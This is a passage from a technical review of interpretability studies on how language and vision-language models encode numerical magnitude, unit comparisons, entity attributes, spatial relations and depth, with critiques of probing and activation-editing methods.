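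Models' own judgements also mix numerical distance with the similarity of the written digits. In the number-similarity ratings that Marjieh and colleagues collected, logarithmic distance explained 61 per cent of the variance. Adding edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other, raised this to 73 per cent.

Cacioli tested whether digits could explain the logarithmic pattern, but considered only how many digits each number had, not which digits they were. Most of the 26 numbers were single digits or round numbers such as 30 and 200, which reveal little about how a model encodes the last digit of 347. The logarithmic pattern is good evidence that models encode approximate size, but it doesn't show whether or how they encode individual digits.

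### 110 centimetres or 1.2 metres

Units make the comparison harder, because the larger number can belong to the smaller quantity. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" For quantities with numbers r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of the margin

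(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

The first bracket compares the numbers and the second compares the units. In base-10 logarithms, with the metre as the base unit, the example gives

(2.04 − 0.08) + (−2 − 0) = 1.96 − 2 ≈ −0.04

The number favours 110 cm and the unit favours 1.2 m. The unit wins by a small amount, so 1.2 m is longer.

Across five base models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and for both lengths and masses, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply near zero. To find out what drives the choices, Sasaki and colleagues measured each model's preference, the difference between the average log-probabilities per token that it gave to the two answers. They then fitted linear models to predict that preference from different cues. These are the R² scores for Qwen3-4B comparing metric lengths, where near ties are pairs with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, meaning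 that the quantities differ by less than a factor of 1.6:

| Cues | All pairs | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| The number difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of those two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

When the two lengths are this close, knowing which number is larger and which unit is larger, even without knowing by how much, helps a great deal in predicting the model's answer, while knowing how the lengths really compare helps very little. Sasaki and colleagues conclude that the model combines rough cues and does not convert both lengths to a common scale.

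The 0.022 overstates the contrast. The fitted lines came from pairs with margins of all sizes, and a straight line fits a yes-or-no preference badly near zero. Suppose margins are spread evenly from −3 to 3 and a model always prefers the correct answer by the same amount. The true margin would then have an R² of 0.75 over all pairs but only about 0.10 for near ties. The sign of the true margin would have been a fairer predictor to compare against.

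The 0.763 is much harder to dismiss. In a near tie between different metric units, the quantity with the larger number always has the smaller unit, as in the example. If the model answered correctly, it would choose the larger number about half the time, and the two signs could not predict its choice. Some of the 0.763 must come from pairs in the same unit, where choosing the larger number is correct, but the rest comes from the model's tendency to favour one cue over the other.

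The same two signs predicted preferences in near ties well for imperial lengths (R² = 0.710), metric masses (0.723) and masses in mixed systems (0.635). They failed for comparisons between metric and imperial lengths (−0.060). A much larger set of cues, including the identities of the units, reached 0.636 on those comparisons.

These results concern models that answer immediately. Sasaki and colleagues also looked at a version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning first. To compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, it converted the first length to 45.97 mm and answered correctly. For easy pairs, it sometimes just wrote that one length was obviously greater.

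### Distributed alignment search

Sasaki and colleagues used distributed alignment search to test whether the model computes with the number difference and the unit difference. The method looks for parts of an activation that behave like the variables in a proposed calculation. It rotates the activation, so that each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, and assigns each variable a block of coordinates. It then replaces each block with the same block from another question and lets the model finish its answer. If the blocks hold the variables, the answer should change as the calculation predicts. Training adjusts the rotation to make this happen as often as possible, and the score is the share of new cases in which the answer matches the prediction.

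For example, the model might read "5 cm or 2 m". The number difference is 0.40 and the unit difference is −2, which sum to −1.60, so the second length is larger. The researcher then copies in the number block from "300 mm or 2 mm", where the difference is 2.18, and the unit block from "4 cm or 7 m", where the difference is still −2. The sum is now 0.18, so the model should switch its answer to 5 cm.

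Each block had 512 dimensions, and half of the test cases required a changed answer, so chance was 50 per cent. At the last token of the second unit, Qwen3-4B's answers matched the prediction in 88 to 96 per cent of cases across the layers and training runs that Sasaki and colleagues list. When they repeated the search with other variables, including the two lengths on a common scale, the scores were above chance but lower at every layer. The variables ranked in the same order in the other models they tried.

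This is good evidence about the order of the calculation. The model seems to compare number with number and unit with unit, then combine the results, whereas a person might first convert 110 cm to 1.1 m. But it is not evidence that the model relies on rough cues, because adding the two differences and checking the sign of the sum is an exact method. The evidence for rough cues is the errors near ties and how well the two signs predict them. An untrained network would be a useful control, because the search trains its own rotation on 20,000 examples.

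### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

A gap like the one Yuchi and colleagues found may arise because the model has worked out which number is larger but fails to use the result. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) gives some evidence that this can happen. It reports that whether a mathematical problem is solvable and whether the model will call it solvable lie along different directions in the activations.

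Information can also be lost when the model converts its scores into an answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small version of Qwen3 whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 per cent of the time. The model's scores for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 89 per cent, but "yes" always scored higher. Requiring a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. Llama-2's tendency to choose by position could hide a similar signal, which would show up in the probabilities it gives to the two numbers. If those probabilities rank the numbers well, much of the gap comes from the threshold for choosing an answer.

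A second possibility is that the probe, rather than the model, makes the comparison. If the activation at the end of the question holds log a along one direction and log b along another, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and read the answer from the sign, even if the model never compared them. This is plausible because Zhu and colleagues found that numbers stay readable at later tokens. The same explanation could apply to Sasaki and colleagues' finding that a linear method could read the logarithmic margin from Qwen3-4B's activations much more accurately than the plain difference in length. The margin is a sum of four logarithms, so the method could have added them itself.

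Yuchi and colleagues reply that their comparison probe beats subtracting two decoded magnitudes, especially when the numbers are close. In four of the seven models, it also beat a probe trained to predict log(a/b) from the same activation. They infer that those models make the comparison internally. But the advantage could come from how the probes were trained, because the comparison probe is penalised for misordering close pairs, while the others have to fit ratios or magnitudes over the whole range. A better test would be to train the comparison probe on sentences that mention both numbers but ask a different question, such as which one comes first. If it still scored about 95 per cent, the probe would probably be computing the comparison itself rather than decoding one the model had already made.

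The third explanation is that the model uses a shortcut to answer, such as copying the answer's position from an example or favouring the larger unit. A shortcut can produce correct answers, so good performance on easy pairs doesn't rule it out. To detect one, researchers can swap the order of the quantities and use pairs in which the larger number has the smaller unit. Several of these explanations can hold at once. Similar gaps appear when vision-language models answer questions about depth.

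## Changing an encoded magnitude to see whether the model uses it

If a model relies on an encoded magnitude, changing that magnitude inside the network should change the model's answer in a predictable way. The template for this test comes from experiments on OthelloGPT, in which editing the board state encoded in the network changed its predicted moves to match the edited board. The rules of Othello fix which moves are legal on that board, so damage to the network is unlikely to explain the match.

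Numerical facts about a person or a town can still be ordered, though they follow no such rules. Increasing an encoded birth year should make the model give a later year, and a larger increase should make it give an even later one.

### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui ran this test on attributes of well-known people and places. For each attribute, they took 1,000 entries from Wikidata, a public database, asked the model a question about each one, such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?", and saved the activation at the last token of the name. They then used partial least squares to find the directions that best tracked the model's own answers, not the true values, so the directions predict what the model will answer even when that answer is wrong.

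In Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, seven directions were enough to predict birth year with an R² of 0.91. The R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six attributes, but only 0.43 for elevation.

Heinzerling and Inui then moved the activations of 100 other people or places along one direction at a time, in 80 steps, and recorded the answers. They made each change in five neighbouring layers and at up to four tokens, because later layers can partly repair an edit made in a single place. These are some of the answers for Popper and for Zittau, a town in eastern Germany:

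| Push | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| +0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The last row gives the rank correlation between the push and the answer over all the steps. The direction that predicted birth years best did not change them most smoothly. Along the first direction, the answer fell to 1619 for moderate negative pushes and then rose again to 1888.

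For Zittau, the rank correlation is nearly perfect, but the model's answers are absurd. The smallest upward push raised the town's population from 40,000 to 10 million, and larger pushes gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui trace these two figures to the populations of China and the Earth, which are common in text. Because a rank correlation only measures order, it shows that pushing along the direction raises or lowers the model's answer, but not that a push of a given size adds a given amount.

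The average correlation was 0.90 for the year someone's career began, 0.88 for elevation, 0.84 for birth year, 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Elevation was the hardest attribute to predict from the activations but one of the easiest to change, so a probe's score is a poor predictor of how well an edit will work.

The edits also changed answers about attributes they were not meant to affect. In Llama-2-7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the attribute that Heinzerling and Inui meant to change and 0.53 for the others, while in Llama-2-13B the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. (The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low values for population and longitude, and may come from a different selection of attributes.) Some of these side effects are correct. For example, editing the birth year also moved the year of death, with a correlation of 0.68, and someone born in 1950 cannot have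 died in 1930. But a birth year has no bearing on a town's elevation. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may use one general direction from small to large and convert it into years, metres or inhabitants depending on the question.

### When one attribute stands in for another

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap with probes, without editing anything. They used partial correlation, which is the correlation between two quantities after allowing for a third. For a probe's predictions p, mass m and size s, it is

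r(p, m | s) = (r(p, m) − r(p, s) · r(m, s)) / √((1 − r(p, s)²)(1 − r(m, s)²))

Takagi and colleagues applied it to attributes such as the area and population of 777 places. A probe's fidelity is the partial correlation between its predictions and the attribute it was trained on, controlling for the second attribute. To measure contamination, they ran the same probe on activations from questions about the second attribute and measured how well it predicted that attribute, controlling for the first.

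In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for population had fidelity above 0.7 and contamination below 0.3. A probe for area had fidelity below 0.6 and contamination above 0.4, so it was partly measuring population. The overlap was worse for people, where a probe trained on career start years predicted birth years better than one trained on birth years did.

Contamination may come from the model rather than the probe. Someone who didn't know a district's area might reasonably guess it from the population, and a language model could do the same. Its activations would then contain an estimate of area based largely on population.

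Mass and size are at least as closely linked as area and population. Suppose that a probe for mass correlates at 0.85 with mass and at 0.90 with size, and that mass and size correlate at 0.95 across the list of objects. The formula gives

r(p, m | s) = (0.85 − 0.90 × 0.95) / √(0.19 × 0.0975) ≈ −0.04

The output of a probe with an apparently good score for mass would then carry no information about mass beyond what size provides. The partial correlation between the probe's output and size, controlling for mass, would be 0.56.

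Intervening on this direction may still not show whether it encodes mass or size. If a researcher pushes "elephant" along it, the model will probably give a greater weight even if the direction encodes size, because bigger animals weigh more. Asking for the elephant's height has a similar problem. An animal of the same shape and density that weighs ten times as much is 2.15 times as tall, so a change in the stated height might mean that the direction encodes size, or that it encodes mass and the model has inferred the height from the mass. A researcher could separate the two with an object of fixed dimensions, such as a crate 40 centimetres wide. If the direction encodes mass, pushing the crate along it should make the crate heavier but leave its width at 40 centimetres.

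Takagi and colleagues also found that unrelated numbers in the prompt can shift activations along these directions, without any direct edit to the activations. When they put worked examples about other people or places before the question, the models' answers moved towards the average of the examples, and the number decoded from the activations shifted too. The answers moved further with more examples and in smaller models. This fits the idea of a general direction for large and small numbers.

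### Cups, tables and lamps

A cup in a described scene could be anywhere, so a model has to get its position from the text. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) defines a spatial world model as a set of objects with positions in three-dimensional space. The definition covers relative position but not distance. In such a model, "left", "above" and "in front" should correspond to directions at right angles to one another, "below" should be the opposite of "above", and "above and left" should be the sum of "above" and "left".

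One study gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 household nouns and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation with 100 per cent accuracy at all three layers tested. This is little evidence that the model represents space, because each sentence states the relation and a program that searched for words such as "above" would do equally well.

The arrangement of the probe directions is more informative, but it is neat only in a reduced space. At layer 24, the directions for left and right were within 15 degrees of being exact opposites. Above and below were 63 degrees from being opposites, and in front and behind were 84 degrees from it, which is close to unrelated. After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the directions to three dimensions, every pair was within about 12 degrees of being opposites. The direction for a diagonal such as "above and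 right" was on average 67 degrees from the sum of its parts in the full activations, and 6 degrees from it in a reduced space. Some of this gap is expected, since activations contain much besides position.

Tehenan and colleagues then added one of the reduced directions to the activation at the last token and had the model say where the object was. The answer matched the added direction every time for above, below and left, but only 79 per cent of the time for right, 62 per cent for in front and 5 per cent for behind. Overall, the edit worked 74 per cent of the time. They suggest that "in front of" is hard to steer because it takes several tokens, but that doesn't explain why the edit rarely worked for "behind", which is a single word.

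The successful edits may have only made "above" a likelier next word, without changing where the model represents any object, since an edit just before the answer could do this. Tehenan and colleagues report no comparison with edits along random directions. A question with a different kind of answer would be a better test. If the text puts a cup above a table and a lamp above the cup, changing the lamp's encoded position to below the table should make the model answer "cup" when asked which object is highest. This result would still show only that the model uses the objects' vertical order. Testing for a magnitude would require scenes that differ in distance, such as one with the lamp 30 centimetres above the cup and another with it three metres above.

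### Erasing a ranking

*Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether models rely on a stored order, such as animals ranked by weight. To decide which of two things is greater, a model can use what the paper calls a geometric strategy, comparing their positions on a scale learned in training, or an algebraic one, working through statements in the prompt.

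The strategies predict opposite effects of distance. If a model reads positions on its scale with random error of standard deviation σ, its chance of ordering two items d ranks apart correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 3, this is 63 per cent for neighbours and 98 per cent for items six ranks apart. Working through statements becomes less reliable with distance, because it takes more steps.

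Russin and colleagues tested 22 open models on five real rankings. One ordered eleven animals by body mass, from the wolf to the elephant, with each about 1.6 times as heavy as the last. The others covered the populations of countries, cities and US states, and the areas of countries. When the prompt included no statements about the ranking, models did better on pairs six ranks apart than on neighbouring pairs in 82 of the 110 combinations of model and ranking. When the prompt instead gave an arbitrary ranking of people by height, 15 of the 22 models did worse on the more distant pairs.

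The first result is what an ordered scale would produce, but rough classes such as large and very large animals would produce it too.

Russin and colleagues used the erasure formula from *LEACE* on Qwen3-32B, with countries, cities and US states ranked by population. At every layer they found the direction that tracked an item's rank, and they erased it wherever the item's name appeared, including in the model's written reasoning. They tested body mass only in behavioural experiments, so the erasure results do not show whether a model needs an encoded scale of weight to compare two animals.

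Erasure made the model less accurate when it answered immediately from what it had learned in training. For US states, it also removed most of the advantage of distant pairs. Erasing a random direction had little effect. Erasure did not reduce accuracy when the model could reason through an ordering given in the prompt, even if that ordering reversed the real one. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the statements harmed these reasoned answers but hardly affected the immediate ones. The model therefore relies on the erased directions when it recalls real-world knowledge, and much less when it works out an ordering from the text.

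However, this comparison changes two things at once. The model answered immediately in the cases where its answers got worse, and reasoned for up to 1,024 tokens in the cases where they did not. Russin and colleagues did not test whether a model with the direction erased could still compare two countries from memory if it first wrote down what it knew about them.

They also tried to reverse the ranking by flipping the sign of each item's position along the direction. This pushed accuracy below chance in small networks they had trained themselves, as expected if the network computes its answers from those positions, but it did not do so in Qwen3-32B. Writing a new, random order along the direction moved Qwen3-32B's immediate answers only slightly towards that order. The model evidently depends on something the direction carries, but the direction does not control its answers the way the encoded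 board controls OthelloGPT's moves. The ranking may also be encoded elsewhere in the activations, where it would conflict with the edited version.

### How an edit can mislead

A large edit can change an answer because it produces an activation unlike any that normally occurs in the network. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a case in which researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When someone asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively exploits the feature. Yet one standard they cite is that a representation should help to explain successful performance, and claiming to be a bridge is not successful performance. The experiment shows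 that the feature can influence the output, but not whether it does so at ordinary strength.

Heinzerling and Inui avoided pushes of this size by staying within the range of values found among real entities. Even so, the edited model gave Zittau, a small German town, the population of the Earth. A value that is normal for China can be very unusual in combination with everything else the model encodes about a small town.

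Random directions are the usual control, as in Cacioli's edits to written numbers, but they are a weak one. In 5,120 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√5120 = 0.014 with any given direction, so a random push barely changes the activation along the directions the model uses. Pushing along the direction for an unrelated attribute is a stricter test, and the side effects Heinzerling and Inui found show how much of an apparent success such a push can account for.

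*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) is a good example of thorough controls, although the researchers disabled attention heads instead of editing a magnitude. They added irrelevant details to physics problems, such as the laboratory's floor area in a problem that asked Qwen2.5-7B for the kinetic energy of a 2-kilogram object moving at 6 metres per second. Raising the floor area from 10 to 80 square metres left the answer at 36 joules but cut the probability of that answer by a factor of 2.8.

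Mishra and colleagues then disabled four heads on 20 problems in which the irrelevant number had the same units as the answer. They scored the result so that 0 meant no change and 1 meant the drop in confidence had disappeared. Disabling the heads scored 1.87, compared with 0.02 for random changes of the same size. This more than reversed the drop, so the heads probably do more than pass on the irrelevant number. They also disabled heads at another layer, inserted activations from other problems, and checked accuracy on 40 further problems for signs of general damage.

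Even when a moderate edit outperforms good controls, it shows influence on only one kind of answer. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model, when deciding who was born first, uses the same direction that influences the birth years it states. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues used comparison questions to find such directions, then changed the models' answers by editing those directions. This extends the evidence from stating a value to comparing values, but both tasks ask about the attribute itself.

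If a model uses an encoded magnitude generally, a single edit to it should have the right consequences even in tasks that never mention the attribute. Suppose a researcher changes the encoded mass of "elephant" from 5,000 kilograms to 500. The model should now rank an elephant below a hippopotamus and above a wolf, answer that it can cross a bridge with a one-tonne limit, and answer that a five-tonne truck can carry ten of them. If the model gives the new weight but still answers that the elephant can't cross the bridge, the edit has changed its answer about weight but not whatever it uses to decide what a bridge can hold.

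## Depth, size and distance in vision-language models

A camera turns an object's true width W into an image width of

w = fW / Z

where Z is the object's depth, meaning its distance from the camera along the direction the camera faces, and f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 1,000, a box 1 metre wide at 5 metres and a box 2 metres wide at 10 metres both span 200 pixels, so the width alone cannot distinguish them.

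The floor usually can. If a level camera is H metres above flat ground, an object at depth Z meets the ground

y = fH / Z

pixels below the horizon. With the camera at 1.5 metres, the base of the near box is 300 pixels below the horizon and the base of the far box is 150 pixels below it. The true width is then Hw/y, which gives 1.5 × 200/300 = 1 metre for the near box and 1.5 × 200/150 = 2 metres for the far one. Other cues include the usual size of familiar objects, haze, and overlap, since a nearer object hides part of a farther one.

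These cues can make a probe for depth look better than it is. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, found that in photographs the lower of two objects was closer in 76 per cent of pairs that clearly differed in height in the picture. The larger object was closer in 58 per cent of pairs that clearly differed in size. A probe trained on such photographs could score well using only an object's height in the picture, much as a probe for mass can score well using length.

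Earlier studies found depth information in image networks. In 2023, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg used linear probes to read depth from Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text. Dan (2026), in *CueClash*, cites studies from 2024 and 2025 that found depth information in image encoders. In a vision-language model, the encoder's output must pass through a language model to affect an answer, and depth information could be lost or go unused there.

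### Height in the picture as a substitute for depth

In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an object's position in a picture affects the model's activation at the object's name in a question about the picture. They placed each rendered object at every point of a four-by-four grid in turn, asked whether the object was there, and saved the activation at its name. Subtracting an object's average activation over all positions removes most of the information about the object itself. Averaging the remainders over many objects gives one vector for each position, which they call a spatial ID.

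They then added these vectors to the names of objects in real photographs to try to reverse the model's answer about where an object was. The answer reversed in about 64 per cent of cases for the median of 11 models, compared with 30 per cent for random vectors of the same length.

The grid has only two dimensions, so a model that relied on it would have to answer questions about depth from positions in the picture. In LLaVA 1.5, the spatial IDs that made "above" more likely also made "front" more likely and "behind" less likely. A model would be expected to learn the opposite from photographs, and the paper pairs "above" with "behind" elsewhere, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. Either way, changing only an encoded height changed the model's answers about depth.

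*Why Far Looks Up* (Min, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this leads to errors. In EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about pictures of indoor scenes, the farther object was higher in the picture in 81 per cent of the depth questions and lower in 11 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 55 per cent correctly when the farther object was higher and 33 per cent when it was lower. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73 and 42 per cent. Training Qwen2.5-VL-3B on two million more spatial questions widened the gap between its two scores from 22 to 37 percentage points.

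Pictures in which the farther object is lower may be difficult for other reasons, so Min and colleagues also rendered scenes inside a tunnel, with objects on the floor, walls and ceiling. Farther objects appear nearer the centre of such a picture, so they are higher if they are on the floor and lower if they are on the ceiling. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.78 when the farther object was higher and 0.36 when it was lower. The figures were 0.95 and 0.88 for Qwen3-VL-235B, and 0.82 and 0.77 for RoboRefer, a small model trained on more than 20 million spatial examples. Models can therefore largely learn to judge distance without relying on height in the picture, at least in simple scenes.

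Min and colleagues looked for the same confusion inside the models. Swapping the two objects in a question reverses the correct answer while the picture stays the same, so the difference between the two activations should reflect the relation between the objects. They averaged these differences separately for "above", "below", "far" and "close", and computed

¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

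This score is 0 if height and depth have unrelated directions and 1 if they share a direction. The listed models scored between 0.28 and 0.61. But a model that represents height and depth separately could still score above 0, because the pictures came from EmbSpatial-Bench, where the farther object is usually higher, and an activation could encode both facts. The score also predicts errors poorly across different models. The original version of Molmo had the lowest score, yet it answered only 35 per cent of questions correctly when the farther object was lower, compared with 60 per cent for RoboRefer, which scored 0.36.

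*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that models use height in the image to judge distance. Its intervention flips the image encoder's code for vertical position top to bottom without changing the picture. Answers that had followed the rule "higher means farther" changed 25 to 36 percentage points more often than other answers.

### Writing decoded depth back into the model

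Zou and Marttinen tested whether a model still represents the correct depth order when it follows a misleading cue. They rendered pairs of simple objects whose depth, apparent size and height in the picture varied independently. When the closer object was higher in the picture, Qwen3-VL-8B picked it in 43 per cent of cases and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B in 7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

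They probed the image tokens, which carry the picture into the language model. They averaged the activations of the tokens covering each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear classifier on the difference to tell which object was closer. In the training scenes, neither size nor height alone predicted the answer. On the scenes where Qwen3-VL-8B was right 43 per cent of the time, the probe's direction ordered the objects correctly 99 per cent of the time.

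The rendered scenes contained fog that thickened with distance, so the probe may have relied partly on how hazy each object looked. Its accuracy on photographs was lower, between 83 and 92 per cent depending on the layer. For pairs in which the closer object was higher, replacing the photograph with a grey image cut the accuracy from 83 to 40 per cent. The probe therefore depended on the picture, but a score below 50 per cent suggests that it also used some information about height from the token positions.

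*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the grey-image test matters. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a probe could tell "above" from "below" with 94 per cent accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 59 per cent of the time. Strengthening the encoded direction raised this to 79 per cent. With a grey image in place of the real one, the answers were just as accurate to begin with, and the intervention improved them by almost as much. The gain therefore seems to come mostly from correcting the model's bias towards answering "above", rather than from recovering hidden knowledge.

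Depth gave a different result. The probe was right 77 per cent of the time, while the model's answers were right 31 per cent of the time. With a grey image, the answers improved to 45 per cent, so something in the original picture was leading the model to the wrong answer. Asking which object was "closer" instead of which was in "front" did not improve the answers.

To test whether the encoded depth can affect answers, Zou and Marttinen wrote the probe's reading back into the model. Let s be +1 if the probe puts object A closer and −1 if it puts object B closer. They changed the activations h to

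h + αmsv for the tokens of A

h − αmsv for the tokens of B

where v is the probe's direction, m is the average length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The edit does not use the true depths in the scene being tested. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the edit, when size or height was misleading.

| Model | Rendered, size | Rendered, height | Photographs, size | Photographs, height |
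|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 50 → 91 | 43 → 71 | 78 → 79 | 75 → 81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 42 → 84 | 7 → 47 | 53 → 65 | 47 → 62 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39 → 45 | 24 → 32 | 71 → 71 | 63 → 63 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 33 → 53 | 47 → 57 | 64 → 57 | 53 → 47 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions had almost no effect, and reversing the depth direction moved the answers the other way, so the effect is specific to that direction. But the edit was very large. In the rendered scenes α was 1 for this model, which made each change as long as an average activation. The probe's output also determines which way to push. The probe was trained on correct depth orders and was almost always right on these scenes, so some of the improvement comes from its training. The experiment shows that a strong depth signal can control the answers of some models, but not how much those models rely on the signal at ordinary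 strength.

The edit's benefit also depends on the pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B was already right 95.7 per cent of the time on CV-Bench, a set of photographs where misleading cues are rare, and the edit lowered this to 93.5 per cent.

### A cube that looks too wide

Dan's benchmark, CueClash, tests five relations: whether one object is closer than another, taller than another, touching another, between two others, or narrow enough to fit between them. Deciding which object is closer requires only the order of two depths, while deciding whether a cube fits through a gap farther away requires correcting both widths for distance. The scenes contain four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat floor. Their sizes do not depend on their shapes, so models cannot use familiar sizes as a cue.

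Each relation has a simple visual cue, such as relative width in pixels for judging whether something fits. Dan balanced the statements so that the cue is right for exactly half of them. The shortcut gap is a model's accuracy when the cue is right minus its accuracy when the cue is wrong. A model that used only the cue would be right half the time and have a gap of 100 points, while a perfect model would have a gap of zero.

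In the image of one scene, a pink cube spans 132 pixels and the gap between a cylinder and a sphere spans 60. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so the cube fits easily. It looks too wide because it is closer to the camera and the gap is seen at a slant. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that the cube would not fit, but all three answered that it would when they also had a map of the scene from above.

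At low reasoning effort, the three models were 18 to 37 points more accurate when the cue was right than when it was wrong, across three levels of difficulty. Their overall accuracies were 76 to 86 per cent. At the middle level, GPT-5.5 answered correctly 96 per cent of the time when the cue was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong.

Two of the relations, "touching" and "between", inflate these gaps. Whenever the cue for touching was wrong, one object hid part of another, and many of the misleading statements about "between" were close to the borderline. Without these two relations, the gaps were 7 to 29 points. Whether an object fits is a better test. The table gives its gaps at the middle level, in points.

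| Information given | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 32 | 65 | 45 |
| Picture and exact pixel measurements | 15 | 68 | 42 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and depths | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| Ground coordinates only | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Across all five relations, the models judged 92 to 96 per cent of statements correctly when given only ground coordinates, and 99 to 100 per cent when the prompt also defined each relation exactly. They can therefore do the geometry, and most of their errors come from recovering the layout from the picture.

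The models make different kinds of errors. In some cases, the object is too wide for the gap but looks narrow enough because it is farther away. A program that only corrects widths for distance gets 87 to 97 per cent of these cases right, but GPT-5.5 got about half. In other cases, the object fits but looks too wide, usually because the gap extends away from the camera and appears foreshortened. The program gets at most 17 per cent of these right. Opus 5.5 had more trouble with foreshortened gaps, but still got 50 to 73 per cent right.

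High reasoning effort reduced the gap for fitting by 15 to 22 points. Opus 5.5's gap fell from 32 to 10 points, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on misleading cases rose from 33 to 57 per cent. The gap over all five relations fell by only 5 to 10 points. Giving Opus 5.5 a zoom tool and a Python interpreter at low reasoning effort reduced its overall gap by about 5 points.

The three models did much better than the older ones when only height was misleading. When Dan put objects on pedestals so that height gave the wrong depth order, the models made one error in 48 answers. On the 88 CV-Bench photographs in which the lower object was farther away, they were still 10 to 22 points less accurate than on the other photographs. Dan suggests that it may be hard to see in some photographs whether two objects stand on the same surface.

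Dan also had the models draw a map of each scene from above, using only the picture. The maps mostly kept the order of depths but squeezed the depths together. Let m be the ratio of depth to width in a model's map, relative to the true layout, and c the same ratio in a map copied straight from pixel positions. The part of the squeezing that the model undoes is

ln(m/c) / ln(1/c)

which is 0 for the copied map and 1 for the true layout. At the middle level, the typical score was 0.60 for Opus 5.5, 0.07 for Gemini and −0.01 for GPT-5.5. Dan estimates about 0.5 for people judging shapes on the ground in real scenes. The maps do not explain individual answers, however. When the cue for fitting was wrong, an error in a model's map was only weakly related to an error in its answer.

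### What a reader of the pixels can do

The activations of these three models are not public, so Dan probed two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The probes predicted each object's position on the ground from the average activation of the image tokens covering it, using 7,002 objects in 1,252 scenes. At layer 16 of the 4B model, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.93 for depth. The model judged only 62 per cent of the statements correctly, and in the maps it drew, the ratio of depth to width was just a quarter of the true ratio.

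These results do not establish that the model contains an accurate three-dimensional layout that it fails to use, because a probe can score well using only measurements taken from the picture. Dan trained the same kind of linear probe on exact measurements of each object, such as the edges of its outline and the point where it meets the floor, and it reached 0.87 without using a neural network. A nonlinear probe given the measurements of every object in the scene reached 0.95.

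Depth is easy to predict because all the objects stand on the same floor. An object's depth has a correlation of −0.94 with its row in the picture, so the row alone gives an R² of 0.88. The linear reader's remaining error comes partly from the curve in this relationship. In the example with the level camera, objects at 5, 10 and 20 metres meet the ground 300, 150 and 75 pixels below the horizon, and no straight line fits these points well. A network that makes the relationship more linear makes depth easier for a linear probe to read without adding any information.

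The 0.93 therefore shows that information in the picture reaches the language model in a convenient form, but not that the model has computed more about the scene than the pixel measurements determine. The positions decoded from the activations also lead to similar mistakes. When Dan used them to decide whether objects fit, the shortcut gap was 27 points, compared with 28 for the linear reader of the pixels.

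The same baseline also weakens the contrast between what the model encodes and what it answers. Dan trained another probe on the activation at the end of the prompt to predict whether the statement was true. On misleading statements, excluding those about which object was closer, the probe was right 66 per cent of the time and the model 51 per cent. A program given only the pixel measurements and the type of statement was right 65 per cent of the time, so the probe could have learned the relations itself from image information retained in the activation.

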